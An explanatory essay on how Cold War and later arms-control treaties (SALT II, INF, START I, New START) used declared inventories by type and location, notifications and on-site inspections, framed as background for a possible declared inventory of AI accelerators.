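# Periodic data exchanges of weapons holdings by type and location, and what a declared inventory of AI accelerators would require

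## What a data exchange is and how inspections test it

In a data exchange, the parties to a treaty give each other lists of their weapons holdings, on a schedule and in an agreed format. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later most European states, used such exchanges to make numerical limits on weapons checkable. Each party's list, called a declaration, states what it holds, in what numbers and where, as of a given date. The other parties then send inspectors to places on the list to compare what they find at each place with the figure declared for it.

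AI governance researchers are interested in this practice because large AI systems also depend on countable equipment. An accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as a data-center GPU from Nvidia, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend processor. An AI data center is a building or campus that houses these chips, often many thousands of them, and supplies their power and cooling. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines rules such as one requiring developers to stop training a model once its offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level. Other governments could hardly check such a rule without knowing where the hardware is, and Baker accepts that states may have to disclose the locations of their data centers. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, since nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy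 facilities and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker also concedes that states would probably accept a smaller burden from AI verification than they did from nuclear weapons verification.

### How the parts fit together

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The treaty had every part of the system. Its text, in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), required a first declaration with figures correct as of November 1, 1987, about five weeks before the signing. A second declaration updated the figures to June 1, 1988, when the treaty entered into force. After that, each party had to report all changes and their net effect within 30 days after the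 end of every six-month period.

Road-mobile missiles could move between the six-monthly exchanges, so the parties also sent each other notifications of individual changes. A party that moved a missile from one listed place to another had to report the move within 48 hours of its completion, with the number of missiles, the points and times of departure and arrival, the mode of transport, and the missile's position at least once every four days on the way. It announced the destruction of missiles 30 days ahead and confirmed it within 48 hours afterwards. Together, the declaration and the notifications give the number of missiles that should be at a base on any given day, which an inspector can compare with the number found there.

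Each party also checked the other's declarations remotely, using national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them, with an exception for ordinary shelters and covers in the areas where missiles operated. Inspectors checked the declarations on site. A baseline inspection tests the first declaration made under a treaty, and later visits test the current figures. The START I treaty of 1991 called these later visits data update inspections, and Willford (1997), in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, describes them as monitoring weapons levels at active facilities. If a count and a declaration disagreed, either party could take the discrepancy to a consultative commission, a standing body of the treaty parties such as the INF treaty's Special Verification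 Commission.

All of this depends on the list being broken down by type and site. Suppose a government declares only that it has 470 missiles. An inspector who finds nine at one base learns almost nothing about that claim, because the other 461 could be anywhere, and so could a hundred undeclared ones. If the government instead declares nine missiles of a named type at a base with given coordinates, an inspector who finds a tenth there can show that the declaration is wrong without counting every missile in the country.

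Such a visit tests a declaration's correctness (whether what a party declared is true), but not its completeness (whether it lists everything it should). Suppose a state declares nine missiles at base A and six at base B. If inspectors count nine at A and eight at B, the declaration is incorrect. If they count nine and six, but the state keeps four more in an undeclared warehouse, every entry is correct but the declaration is incomplete, and inspectors could visit A and B every week without discovering the other four.

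The INF Treaty addressed part of this problem by restricting where missiles could be. They had to be in the listed deployment areas, bases and support facilities, or in transit between them for no more than 25 days. A single satellite photograph of a missile at an unlisted location, with no matching notification of transit, was therefore evidence of a violation, even without a count of the national total. The rule still relied on someone seeing the missile. Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities in the years when it concentrated on declared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

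### From SALT II's totals to the INF memorandum

Eight years before the INF Treaty, the same two governments exchanged far less data. SALT II, signed in June 1979, capped the combined number of heavy bombers and launchers of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. The accompanying memorandum (copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, 1979) is a table of ten categories with one number per country in each. The parties agreed that on November 1, 1978, the United States had 1,054 launchers of intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 1,398. Each side then declared its own numbers for the day of signature. Over those seven and a half months, the number of Soviet launchers of multiple-warhead intercontinental missiles rose from 576 to 608, and the number of American heavy bombers fell from 574 to 573.

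The Soviet launchers and bombers of 1978 add up to 2,504, which exceeded the treaty's ceiling of 2,400, falling to 2,250 from 1981, as printed in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The table named no silo field, submarine base or airfield, and the treaty gave neither side a right to visit one. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, verification rested on national technical means, with no physical presence inside the other's territory. This was workable for large, fixed objects such as silos, which satellites could count. SALT II never entered into force, and in 1986 President Reagan abandoned its limits, citing Soviet violations.

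Satellites were a weaker check on the missiles covered by the INF Treaty, because many of them moved on trucks and could be kept under a roof. The treaty's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (Federation of American Scientists, 1987) opens with national totals much like those of SALT II, including the 470 deployed Soviet intermediate-range missiles in the example above, and then breaks them down by base. One entry covers Rechitsa, a base in Byelorussia for the SS-20, the newest Soviet intermediate-range missile. It gives the latitude and longitude to the second of arc (about 30 meters on the ground) and lists six missiles, six launchers, six launch canisters and six fixed structures for launchers. The entry for Greenham Common in England lists 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers, including five spares of each.

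A list like this only works if both sides agree on what counts as one missile, so the treaty set counting rules. If a ballistic missile was stored in separate stages, its longest stage counted as a whole missile. A launch canister for an intermediate-range missile also counted as a missile, unless its owner could convince the other side that it was empty. The memorandum also listed lengths, diameters and weights for each type so that inspectors could identify what they saw.

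The United States was more willing to give such a document to an adversary than to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Some Could Become Museum Pieces* reported that when the treaty was new, the State Department released the main text and the protocols but withheld the 140-page memorandum because, it said, terrorists could use the precise locations.

### The baseline inspections of 1988

That summer, inspectors tested the updated declarations of June 1, 1988, which listed each side's treaty-limited items (equipment that each party had to declare because the treaty restricted it). According to an official history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States declared 2,332 items, including 846 missiles, at 31 sites, and the Soviet Union declared 5,439 items, including 1,846 missiles, at 130 sites. Inspections could begin 30 days after the treaty entered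 into force and had to end by day 90, so the teams worked from July 1 to August 29.

The first American inspection, at Rechitsa, shows how the procedure kept the host from preparing a particular site. Sixteen hours before landing in Moscow, the American side sent its arrival time and the names of the team, which could have no more than ten members, but not the name of the base. The team leader named Rechitsa only after at least four hours in the country. The Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team there, according to the same history. The base commander briefed the inspectors for about an hour, with a diagram of the site and the exact number of items on it. The inspectors then had up to 24 hours to search and count, and finished in about eight. Both team leaders signed a report in English and Russian that recorded the numbers seen.

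An American officer described the task as "basically to count and record" in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*. Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, wrote in a chapter on the first inspections that his people recorded their findings and sent the data to Washington, where other officials judged compliance (Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*).

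Inspectors also had to be reasonably sure what they were counting, so one team from each side measured the other's missiles instead of relying on the declared dimensions. The American team visited six Soviet elimination sites and picked a missile, a launcher and a piece of associated equipment at random from each group. Soviet officials at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying that the missile became unstable outside it, but they eventually agreed. According to Lajoie, the inspectors measured and weighed its two stages with American instruments. These measurements became the standard for later inspections.

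By the end of August, American teams had carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites and Soviet teams had carried out 31, according to the account on the Federation of American Scientists' site. The On-Site Inspection Agency's later *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives 117 and 34. The sources also disagree on the number of Soviet sites, with Lajoie giving 133 "inspectable activities" at 117 locations. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit, since a single location could hold several facilities that the treaty treated separately.

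The inspectors on both sides recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the two declarations' total of 7,771. That gap could have arisen without a false declaration, because the Soviet Union began destroying missiles in July, before the last baseline visits, and some declared plants were closed to baseline inspectors. At Votkinsk, where workers had assembled the SS-20, American monitors were instead posted permanently at the factory gate.

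Inspectors also visited sites declared empty, where they could refute a count of zero as easily as any other count. The Soviet Union had declared that 16 sites had no missiles, support systems or activity left, and American teams inspected all 16. Soviet teams inspected five such American sites.

### What a sample of visits can find

Visiting nearly every declared site is expensive, and the INF parties did it only once. Afterwards, each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. START I and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe also limited the number of inspections. Under such limits, inspectors check a sample of the declared entries, and simple probability gives the chance that the sample includes a false one.

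Let N be the number of declared sites, d the number whose declared figures are false, and n the number that inspectors visit, chosen at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Inspectors can make C(N, n) different selections, and C(N−d, n) of them avoid every false site. The chance of visiting at least one false site is therefore

P = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n).

If inspectors visit 15 of 60 declared sites at random, 45 go unvisited. If six sites are false, the chance that inspectors miss the first is 45/60. Given that, the chance that they miss the second is 44/59, and so on to 40/55 for the sixth. Multiplying the six fractions gives about a 0.16 chance of missing them all, so inspectors have about an 84 percent chance of visiting at least one false site. If only one site is false, their chance of visiting it is 15/60, or 25 percent.

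An inspection quota that gives a 95 percent chance of visiting at least one false site would need 23 visits if six of the 60 sites are false, and 57 if only one is. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a declaration that is wrong at many sites than one that is wrong at a single site. On this arithmetic, a government that wants to hide 30 missiles would do better to put them all at one base than to spread them over six. If the single false site stays false for five years and inspectors visit a new random sample of 15 of the 60 sites each year, their chance of visiting it at least once rises to about 76 percent.

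The formula assumes that inspectors recognize a false entry whenever they visit the base it describes. If they notice it only four times in five, the 25 percent chance of detection drops to 20 percent. The assumption was reasonable for missiles, because the objects were large, the teams had reference measurements, and nine hours gave a base little time to correct its numbers before the inspectors arrived. The formula also assumes that inspectors choose bases at random and that the host cannot predict their choice. Inspectors may do better than chance if satellite images or other intelligence point them to a suspicious base, or worse if they keep returning to convenient ones.

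The calculation covers only declared sites. N is the number of sites on the list, so inspecting all of them raises P to 100 percent for any false entry but does not change the chance of finding an unlisted warehouse. Lajoie reminded his audience that INF was not "an anyplace, anytime" regime and that his teams could inspect only what the memorandum listed. The SS-23 missiles revealed in Eastern Europe in 1990 were outside the declared sites, so no baseline or short-notice inspection would have reached them.

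## The START I Memorandum of Understanding

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on July 31, 1991. Unlike the INF Treaty, whose lists shrank to nothing as the two sides destroyed their missiles, START I let each country keep up to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, counted as carrying no more than 6,000 warheads. Its lists therefore had to stay accurate for the 15 years the treaty was in force, from December 5, 1994, to December 5, 2009.

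The lists are in the treaty's Memorandum of Understanding, a legally binding document with four short sections of totals and ten annexes, lettered A to J. According to the official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the parties exchanged more data than under the INF Treaty. The data covered much of each side's strategic infrastructure, including facilities closed to inspectors. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, and Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took on its treaty obligations.

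### Totals, types and bases

Section I of the memorandum lists how many warheads each type of missile is counted as carrying. The treaty assigned a fixed number to each type because counting the actual warheads on thousands of missiles would have been impractical. The section also gives each type's throw-weight, roughly the payload that the missile can lift, to the nearest 50 kilograms. The entries below come from the Federation of American Scientists' (1991) summary of the figures for September 1, 1990. The third column is total warheads divided by the number of missiles deployed.

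| Weapon | Number deployed | Warheads attributed to each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 (Soviet, silo) | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| SS-24 (Soviet, rail-mobile) | 33 | 10 | 330 |
| SS-25 (Soviet, road-mobile) | 288 | 1 | 288 |
| SS-N-18 (Soviet, submarine) | 224 | 3 | 672 |
| Minuteman III (American, silo) | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| B-1 (American, bomber) | 95 | 1 | 95 |

The last column uses an assigned number of warheads for each type of missile or bomber, so nobody had to count warheads to fill it in. A B-1 counts as one warhead, although it could carry many more weapons. The SS-N-18 counted as seven until the parties lowered the number to three, a change that Section III records.

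Section II lists the totals subject to the treaty's main limits. In September 1990 the Soviet Union had 2,500 deployed missiles and bombers with 10,271 attributed warheads, and the United States had 2,246 with 10,563. The treaty required each to remove more than 40 percent of these warheads. Section IV covers items with separate limits, such as test launchers, training launchers and spare missiles for mobile launchers.

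Annexes A, B and C break these totals down by base. Annex A covers intercontinental missiles, their launchers and their support equipment, Annex B covers submarine missiles, and Annex C covers heavy bombers. Annex D lists missiles at space-launch sites, because a satellite launcher can use the same first stage as a missile. Annex E, empty at signature, was for facilities that a party later eliminated. Annexes F, G and H give the dimensions and other technical characteristics of missiles, bombers and long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Annex I contains other lists, including museum pieces, factories with permanent monitors, airports where inspectors could enter the country, and the names each side used for each weapon. Annex J contains rules for coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and measurements.

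On the form, "NONE" meant a party had no such item, a dash meant the category did not apply to it, and a blank meant the data did not exist yet but the party would supply them later.

In October 1992, the parties corrected the number of silo training launchers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana from one to zero. They did this through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's consultative commission, whose second agreement appears in the same collection as the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*. The correction lowered the total of training launchers for the Minuteman II missile from four to three in Annex A, and the American total for all missiles from 11 to 10 in Section IV. Because the base entries had to agree with the totals in both places, a reader could find some errors by addition, without visiting a base.

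An item's listed location was not always its physical location. The parties listed a missile submarine under overhaul at its home base, because listing the shipyard would have brought inspectors close to sensitive naval technology. According to the commentary, this was acceptable because satellites could generally track submarines. American submarines operating from Holy Loch in Scotland were listed under a missile facility in Charleston, South Carolina, because the United States did not consider the Scottish operation "basing" under the treaty.

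### Coordinates, site diagrams and photographs

START gave locations less precisely than the INF Treaty, generally to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or about one nautical mile. According to the commentary on Annex J hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side had worried that finer coordinates would have military value. A position accurate to a mile is enough to find a missile base on a satellite image, but it may not distinguish two similar facilities that are close together, so the owner had to add seconds if two locations of the same type or appearance were within one minute of each other. If the other party still could not tell two entries apart, it could send a query explaining why they looked alike. The owner then had 15 days to describe the difference or give better coordinates.

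Each party also supplied a scale diagram of every facility open to inspection. Under the rules in the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU*, the diagram had to show the facility's boundary, its road and rail entrances, a reference point with coordinates, and an arrow to true north. It also had to show every structure that housed declared items, and every structure intended for such items and large enough for them, unless its entrance was too small for an item to fit through. For underground structures, it had to mark the entrances and the outline.

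The boundary determined where inspectors could go. They could generally inspect everything inside it, although silo training launchers were an exception. If a party wanted to redraw the boundary to exclude structures, it had to explain what it would do with each one, and the commission had to agree on the new boundary and on inspections of the excluded part. New buildings inside the boundary did not require a new diagram straight away. Escorts gave arriving inspectors an updated copy, which saved both sides from revising diagrams all year.

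Each party also supplied black-and-white photographs of its missiles, launchers and bombers, at least 18 by 24 centimeters, with a measuring gauge beside the object. It declared dimensions under two meters to the nearest centimeter and longer ones to the nearest ten centimeters. The parties agreed on different definitions of "length" for different purposes. To recognize a known missile, they could measure the first stage from the edge of its engine nozzle to the point where it separates in flight. To decide whether a missile was a new type, they measured the motor case or fuel tank instead, because an owner could not easily change either without redesigning the stage.

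Annex J also has the main confidentiality rule. Only the party that had supplied coordinates or site diagrams could publish them, unless the parties agreed otherwise. The Soviet Union had insisted on keeping the coordinates in a separate classified agreement, although American officials gave the Senate copies of the diagrams. The commission's third agreement corrects coordinates, and the US State Department published only its title and a note that the text is confidential. The published treaty documents therefore showed how many training launchers Malmstrom had, but not their exact positions or the layout of the base.

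### The reporting schedule

The memorandum was already out of date when the two sides signed it. They had chosen September 1, 1990, as the effective date for its figures so that each side could study the other's data before signing. Between that date and the signing, the Soviet Union eliminated its only submarine with SS-N-17 missiles. The memorandum still listed the submarine's 12 launchers because they had existed on the effective date, and they were due to be removed at the first update.

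The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* sets out the timetable for updates. Each party had to provide a complete new set of figures within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force on December 5, 1994, which made the deadline January 4, 1995. The figures had to be correct as of December 5. Full updates were then due within 30 days after the end of each six-month period. The first period began on the first day of the next month, January 1, and ended on June 30, so the first of these updates was due by July 30. A party could replace some of the later annexes with a statement that nothing had changed, but it had to send the figures for missiles, submarines and bombers in full every time.

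Between the six-monthly updates, a party had five days to report most changes in the data. Each notification gave the number and type of items, their location and the date of the change. If an accident destroyed a missile, for example, the owner also had to report the approximate location and date of the loss, and the circumstances if known. The notifications included coordinates where the location required them, but the six-monthly updates did not.

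A party also had to announce a new facility at least 30 days before it came into use for treaty-limited items, and a new missile factory at least 90 days before the first missile left it. By February 1 each year, it sent a forecast of the forces it expected to have at the end of December. The forecast was not binding, but the party had to give at least 30 days' notice before its deployed weapons of any type exceeded the forecast number.

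The messages went through dedicated communication centers, which in Washington and Moscow were the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, the messages were meant to help the other side understand what its satellites detected and prepare its inspections. If a submarine had been converted inside a covered building, where satellites might not detect the work, its owner had to report the day it came out.

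### Following a mobile missile

Inspectors could count a mobile missile twice or miss it entirely if it moved between visits, so each one had a unique identifier by which they could recognize it. The memorandum had no category for these identifiers, so the parties exchanged them separately. Within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party reported the identifier and location of every mobile missile it had.

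Suppose Russia keeps a spare SS-25 at a storage facility. The missile leaves by rail on March 1, 1995, and reaches the road-mobile missile base at Teykovo on March 4. Russia has until March 6 to report the transit, including the missile's type and identifier, both facilities, both dates and the mode of transport. The move also changes two entries in Annex A, because the storage facility has one missile fewer and Teykovo has one more. Russia would normally have to report such a change within five days, but one event requires only one notification, so the transit report is enough. In its update for June 30, Russia gives the new numbers for both facilities, while its total of spare missiles stays the same.

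If the crew then loads the missile onto a launcher, it becomes a deployed missile, and Russia reports the change within five days, again with the identifier. Moving that launcher and its missile to another base is a relocation. As in the INF Treaty, the move may take no more than 25 days and Russia must report it within 48 hours, but Russia must also give at least 24 hours' notice and include the identifier in its report. No more than 15 percent of deployed road-mobile launchers, or five if that is more, may be away from their bases for relocation at one time.

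An American team that inspects Teykovo in August can count the missiles and read their identifiers. Suppose the count matches Russia's reports, but one identifier belongs to a missile that Russia has reported at another base. Either Russia failed to report a movement or a missile is unaccounted for somewhere else, and a count alone would have missed the discrepancy. Inspectors had no right to read the identifiers of mobile-type missiles that sat in silos, or of missiles on launchers that could not return to base because of circumstances beyond the owner's control.

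Inspectors could use the identifier to track a missile through its elimination. In 2000 the parties agreed that Ukraine could eliminate its SS-24s in two phases, destroying the launch canister and many smaller parts first and the rocket motor cases later. The terms are in the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*, a collection of the commission's shorter understandings. Ukraine had to supply information linking each part to the missile's identifier, and inspectors could check the link in both phases. The missile came off the count only when inspectors had confirmed all its parts and Ukraine had completed both phases. Without these checks, Ukraine might have shown inspectors the same motor case twice and removed two missiles from its list.

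### How inspectors tested the figures

Before the treaty entered into force, each side exhibited its missiles and bombers so that the other could check their declared dimensions and distinguishing features. Inspectors then checked the first updated figures for each site in baseline inspections. After that, each party could carry out up to 15 data update inspections a year at listed facilities. Inspectors also visited new facilities, and they examined the front sections of deployed missiles to check that no missile had more warheads than its attributed number.

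When a team arrived to check the data for a facility, its escorts gave it a site diagram showing where the declared items were. The parties limited what could leave the site while a team was on its way. At a bomber base, for example, most heavy bombers of the types based there had to stay within the inspection site. At a submarine base, submarines in the water were outside the site's boundary, so inspectors on a data update inspection could not check the number of launchers on them, but they could check the spare missiles on shore.

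Inspectors also had to distinguish real missiles from training models, and the commission specified physical differences for each type. A training model of the SS-25 had two holes, each at least 15 millimeters wide, through its launch canister. One of them lined up with a third hole drilled through the motor casing into the inert propellant. A Minuteman training model had a triangular notch at least ten centimeters high in one of its nozzles. These marks were useful because they were visible to inspectors and altered the missile itself.

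The Minuteman II and Minuteman III were harder to tell apart because they used the same first stage. The United States put a permanent decal on each stage with the Roman numeral II or III, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents*. A decal is weaker evidence than a hole in the motor because it shows only what the owner chose to put there. It was acceptable here partly because the treaty did not limit the number of Minuteman missiles in storage.

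All these checks started from the list of declared facilities. The treaty also provided for continuous monitoring at missile factories, to make undeclared production of mobile missiles harder. American monitors were already posted at Votkinsk in Russia under the INF Treaty. Under START, they watched the perimeter and gates there and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, but had no right to enter the rest of either plant. They could therefore count new missiles without learning how workers built them. These counts and the identifiers gave the United States a running account of additions to the stock, but not of missiles that had left a factory before the monitors arrived.

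A party might also have assembled missiles at a different plant. Suspect-site inspections addressed that possibility, but despite their name they could take place only at facilities listed in Annex I, which included plants that made missiles at least as large as the smallest mobile one. In 2001 the parties agreed that inspectors at these facilities could read and record the identifiers of all mobile missiles and first stages present. The identifiers helped because some of the facilities were allowed to hold such missiles, so a missile's presence alone did not prove secret assembly. A missile whose identifier was missing from all earlier notifications would have been much stronger evidence of it.

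### Errors and disagreements

Listing a figure in the memorandum did not mean that the other party agreed with it, unless the text specifically said so. According to the American commentary, this allowed a party to question a figure later without being told that it had already accepted it by signing. The main exception was Section I, where the parties agreed on the initial warhead numbers and throw-weights for existing missiles. These values were counting rules, so without an agreed value for the SS-18, for instance, the parties could not have calculated whether the Soviet Union was within its limits.

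A declared figure could also be accurate and exceed a limit. The Soviet Union declared 37 fixed test launchers, while the treaty allowed 25. The limit took effect only when the treaty entered into force, so the excess was not yet a violation, but the Soviet Union had to remove 12 launchers before then. If the parties had accepted only declarations that complied with the limits, the Soviet Union would have had a reason to leave those 12 off the list.

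Some errors were clerical. Annex I swapped the American names for two Soviet aircraft. The M-4 should have been listed as Bison A and the 3MS-2 as Bison B. The United States prepared to inform the Soviet Union of the mistake, which could be settled without inspecting an aircraft. Another correction, made in 1992, raised the memorandum's total of Soviet spare missiles for mobile launchers from 60 to 66. A new footnote explained that the additional six were SS-24s of the variant built for silos, so the increase did not reflect more mobile missiles.

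Questions that the parties could not settle by exchanging messages went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. It could change the memorandum without a formal treaty amendment, as long as this did not affect any party's substantive rights or obligations. After the Soviet breakup it had five member governments, but an agreement needed signatures from only two, one of them the United States. The others then had 30 days to accept it or object, and silence normally counted as consent. Any government could also call a special session about an urgent compliance concern, although in practice this meant a concern between the United States and one of the other four.

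Much of the commission's work concerned the form itself. Its first joint statement, in December 1991, added a designation for each parking site at bases for rail-mobile missiles, so that a party could specify which site it wanted displayed to its satellites. In 1994 the commission dealt with Russian SS-N-8 submarine missiles that were shorter than their declared length because they were stored without their detachable front portions. Russia supplied photographs and a length of 12.1 meters for the shortened missile, and agreed to add a footnote to Annex F. The United States gained the right to measure the first one it encountered. In 2000 the commission decided that bombers damaged beyond repair would stay in the total, marked with an asterisk and a footnote giving their location, until their owner had eliminated them.

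By December 1995, a year after the treaty entered into force, inspections had led to more specific questions. Russian inspectors had noticed an inert mock-up of a Poseidon submarine missile at the Navy museum in Washington. It had been on display since 1980, but the United States had left it off the list in Annex I. The American delegation described the omission as inadvertent and promised to include the mock-up in the next update. In response to a question about a launcher at the Vandenberg test range in California, the United States also issued a new site diagram that put the launcher inside the inspectable area.

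Other answers relied on assurances. At Bershet', a Russian base for rail-mobile missiles, the site diagram omitted some rail spurs near the entrance. The United States dropped its questions on the understanding that Russia would not keep missiles or their declared support equipment there. The United States, in turn, stated that a device at its Kings Bay submarine training facility could not store or launch a missile, and said it considered the issue resolved. None of these cases involved an undeclared operational missile, and each was narrow enough to answer with a changed document or a specific promise.

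The parties found it harder to agree on how to classify an old missile, the Minuteman I. Its first stage had the same dimensions as those of the Minuteman II and III, and the United States had 26 Minuteman I first stages left in May 1996. American officials reported their number and location every six months under the rules for "former types," meaning missiles no longer in service. Russia accepted that those rules applied but still said that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III. The American delegation called this illogical and said the disagreement had no practical effect because the treaty did not limit the number of either missile in storage.

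A dispute about warheads bore more directly on the treaty's limits. The Minuteman III counted as carrying three warheads, and Russian inspectors complained that the covers and screens on its front section made it difficult to confirm that it carried no more than three. By June 1997 the Americans had begun lifting parts of a safety screen so that inspectors could see the whole length of the front section. When one team asked, the escorts also loosened the soft covers so that the fabric draped over the warheads and showed their approximate size and shape. The United States said these steps should fully resolve the Russian concerns, but maintained that its earlier practice had also complied with the treaty.

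## New START's twice-yearly database, 2011 to 2026

START I expired in December 2009, and its inspections and six-monthly updates ended with it. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in Prague on April 8, 2010, and the treaty entered into force on February 5, 2011. Each side had seven years to get down to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third limit, of 800, covered launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so a missile tube on a submarine in overhaul still counted toward it.

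The negotiators kept START I's basic system, including a database of numbers, types and locations, but simplified it to make it cheaper to run, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026). They also changed what the database recorded about each missile.

### Actual warheads and more identifiers

New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, whereas START I had counted an assigned number of warheads for each missile. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The new total was more accurate but harder to check, because a Minuteman III with one warhead looks the same from above as one with three.

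The parties kept an artificial number for bombers, counting each as one warhead although the largest load was 16 to 20. Neither country normally had nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors counting actual loads would have found none.

Under START I, only mobile missiles had unique identifiers, but New START required one for every long-range missile and heavy bomber. According to the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner applied the identifier with its own technology and could not change it afterwards. On a missile, it went on the first stage, and the owner repeated it on the launch canister and on or near the launcher. Identifiers were especially useful for spare missiles, because New START did not limit their number. The parties could still follow each spare from place to place and notice if an unfamiliar one appeared.

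The parties also gave up the permanent monitors at factory gates. Instead, Russia notified the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fueled missile left the Votkinsk plant and again when it arrived, so the United States knew when and where to look with its satellites.

### Updates, notifications and inspections

Each party sent its first figures within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement*. Updates followed every six months, as under START I. The first was due by September 30, 2011, and the 23rd by the end of September 2022.

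The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists the warhead figures in each update. Each party gave its national total, separate totals for land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and the number of warheads on deployed missiles at each base open to inspection.

The two governments also sent each other notifications between updates, as they had under START I, for example when a bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. They had exchanged more than 2,300 by May 17, 2012, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At that rate, about 150 a month, the total would have passed 20,000 before Russia stopped sending them in February 2023.

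Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The other eight were Type Two, at places that held only non-deployed equipment, such as storage depots, repair facilities and test ranges. Inspectors could also use a Type Two inspection to visit a facility that a party had taken off the list. Each side used all 18 in 2011. If they kept this up until February 2020, they made 324 inspections between them in nine years.

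### A Type One inspection

Suppose an American team flies to Russia to inspect a base for silo missiles. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base and the type of inspection. The Russian side then has one hour to put restrictions into effect at the base. After that, it may not remove missiles, or closed vehicles large enough to hold one, until the team has chosen what to inspect. It also may not open closed silo doors or begin loading or unloading warheads. At a submarine base, it would also have to keep its missile submarines out of dry dock and within the waters shown on an agreed diagram.

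At the base, the Russian escorts declare the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile there. The American inspectors then choose one missile to check, so Russia has to commit to a figure for every missile before it knows which one it will be.

At the silo, the inspectors use a satellite navigation receiver to check its coordinates against the database. They watch from nearby while the host opens the silo and removes the front section of the missile, which carries the warheads. The host may prepare the front section in a room out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors can first check the room for other front sections or loose reentry vehicles, and they can watch or seal the exits during the work.

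The host may also cover each reentry vehicle to hide its design. Russian inspectors had complained about American covers under START I, and New START has detailed rules for them. Inspectors can look at soft covers and measure hard ones before the host puts them on. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five meters away and count the covered reentry vehicles.

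If there is another object on the front section that the host says is not nuclear, the escorts may use a neutron detector to show this. They measure the background radiation twice, at least 50 meters from the missile, and average the results. Call the average B. They then take two readings close to the object, normally after moving it away from the missile. If the average of those readings is no more than

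B + 4√B,

rounded up to a whole number, the object passes as non-nuclear. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. If the counts vary at random in the usual way, √B is the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages. A harmless object would therefore fail the test by chance only about three times in 100,000.

With ten Type One inspections a year, each side could check the warheads on at most ten of the other's missiles. Suppose a country has 450 missiles and secretly adds one warhead to each of 90 of them. By the sampling formula for false sites, inspectors who choose ten missiles at random have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false figure. If the country adds a warhead to only nine missiles, the chance drops to about 18 percent. The inspections were therefore likely to detect a large violation of the 1,550-warhead limit, but unlikely to detect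 a violation of a few warheads.

### What the public saw

In *New START Data Exchange*, Kristensen, who studies nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, reported that an American official told him after the first exchange in 2011 that "all exchanges are classified." The public had learned much more under START I, when the United States released the memorandum, with its figures for each weapon and facility, to anyone who asked. Kristensen argued that withholding this detail could create mistrust and make it harder to bring other nuclear states into arms control.

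The two governments did publish overall totals. On March 1, 2022, for example, Russia had 526 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,474 deployed warheads, and 761 launchers and bombers in total, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The American government also knew how many of these warheads were at each Russian base and where each missile was. Outsiders had only the three totals, so they could not look for errors by adding up the entries for each Russian base, as readers of the START I memorandum could.

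### The dispute over converted launchers

A party could take a launcher or bomber off the list without destroying it, by converting it so that it could no longer launch a long-range missile or carry nuclear weapons. The United States converted its B-1B bombers, held an exhibition to show that they could no longer use nuclear weapons, and then stopped counting them toward the treaty's limits.

Russia objected to some later conversions. The United States had disabled 56 launch tubes for Trident II missiles, four on each of its 14 submarines, and converted 41 B-52H bombers. Russia said the United States had wrongly removed these and four other items, 101 in all, from its total. If Russia was right, any declared American total above 699 actually exceeded the limit of 800.

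The United States and Russia could agree that a submarine had 24 tubes, four of them disabled, and still disagree about whether to count 24 or 20. They needed to agree on how thoroughly the United States had to disable a tube before it stopped being a launcher. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis said it was hard to get information from the Navy about how it had disabled the tubes. His impression was that the change was "fairly reversible," and that nobody had poured concrete into them.

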